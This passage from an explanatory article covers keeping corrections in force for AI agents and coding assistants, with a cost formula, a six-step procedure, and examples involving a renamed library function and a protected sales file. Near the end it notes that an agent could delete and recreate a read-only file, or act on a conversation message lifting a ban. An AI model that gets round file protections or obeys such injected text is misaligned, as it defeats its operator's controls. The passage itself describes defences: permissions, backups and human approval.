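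The programmer can estimate whether a firmer method is worth it. Let *p* be the probability that the correction is true and *r* the chance that the firmer method prevents a harmful reversion. If the correction is false, let *k* be the extra chance that the firmer method keeps the error in place after evidence against it appears. If a lost true correction costs A and a retained false one costs B, the firmer method pays when

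p / (1 − p) > kB / (rA)

Suppose *r* is 0.2, *k* is 0.6 and the two errors are equally harmful. The odds that the correction is true must then be better than 3 to 1, so *p* must exceed 75%. If retaining a false correction would be ten times as harmful, for example because it would corrupt a database, *p* must exceed about 97%.

How easily a correction can be withdrawn also depends on where it was made. A reminder is easy to change, but earlier copies stay in the conversation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that seven models tended to favour earlier evidence when statements in the context conflicted, so a late retraction may not be enough. Undoing a change to the weights is harder. According to *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), researchers can reverse selected edits and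 largely preserve the rest, but reversing many at once is more difficult.

Checking the model's output against an outside source largely avoids the trade-off. A rule that rejects `load_frame` enforces whatever the programmer believed when she wrote it, while a test that runs each script with the installed library rejects `load_frame` only as long as that name fails. The test would also expose her mistake if `open_frame` had never existed. Kwon's staff directory worked for the same reason, though an outside source is only useful if it's correct.

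### A decision procedure

The programmer can work through these steps in order and stop when her tests show that the correction holds well enough for the task.

1. Confirm that the correction is true, or that the person who gave the instruction had the authority to do so. Record which versions, files or dates it covers.
2. If a program can test the result of an action, run that test every time and send any error back to the model.
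3. If the correction must outlast the session or a compaction, store its exact words and its source where no summariser will rewrite them.
4. Put one specific sentence just before each request that depends on it, and remove earlier mistakes from the history where possible.
5. Consider steering or training only with an open model, and only if many sessions need the correction and simpler methods still fail.
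6. Decide who can withdraw it, then test that withdrawing it works.

For the renamed function, she first loads a small file with `open_frame` in the installed version. This takes a minute and settles whether she is right. She then has her software run every import routine on that file before accepting a script. If a script fails, the error message shows the model which call to replace.

Her stored note could read, "From version 3, `open_frame` loads a table; source: release notes for version 3." It leaves out the old name and limits the correction to the new version. Her software adds the note to any request about importing data. After each new release, she reruns the test and replaces the note if the name has changed.

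Training isn't worth the trouble for one function, but it might be for a company with its own open model, hundreds of renamed functions and thousands of sessions a day. That company should use varied examples for every change, retest the earlier changes after each round of training, and keep running the scripts, because the library will change again.

The instruction never to overwrite the sales file contains no fact to verify, so the first step is to establish who may grant an exception and what counts as overwriting. The second is to make the file read-only for the account that runs the agent. This works even if the model no longer has any record of the rule. But on many systems, an agent that can write to the folder can still delete the file and create another with the same name, so she should also protect the folder and keep a backup somewhere the agent can't reach.

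She should still state the rule in the system prompt and repeat it before tasks that involve the file, so that the agent plans to save its results elsewhere instead of running into an error. To grant an exception, she changes the permission herself. The file then stays protected even if the agent reads a message in the conversation lifting the ban and acts on it.

Some prohibitions, such as never hinting at an unannounced merger, are too vague for a program to check. A reminder before each outgoing message would help, but none of the reminders that Leins and colleagues tested stopped drift completely. If a single hint would do serious harm, a person should approve each message before the agent sends it.
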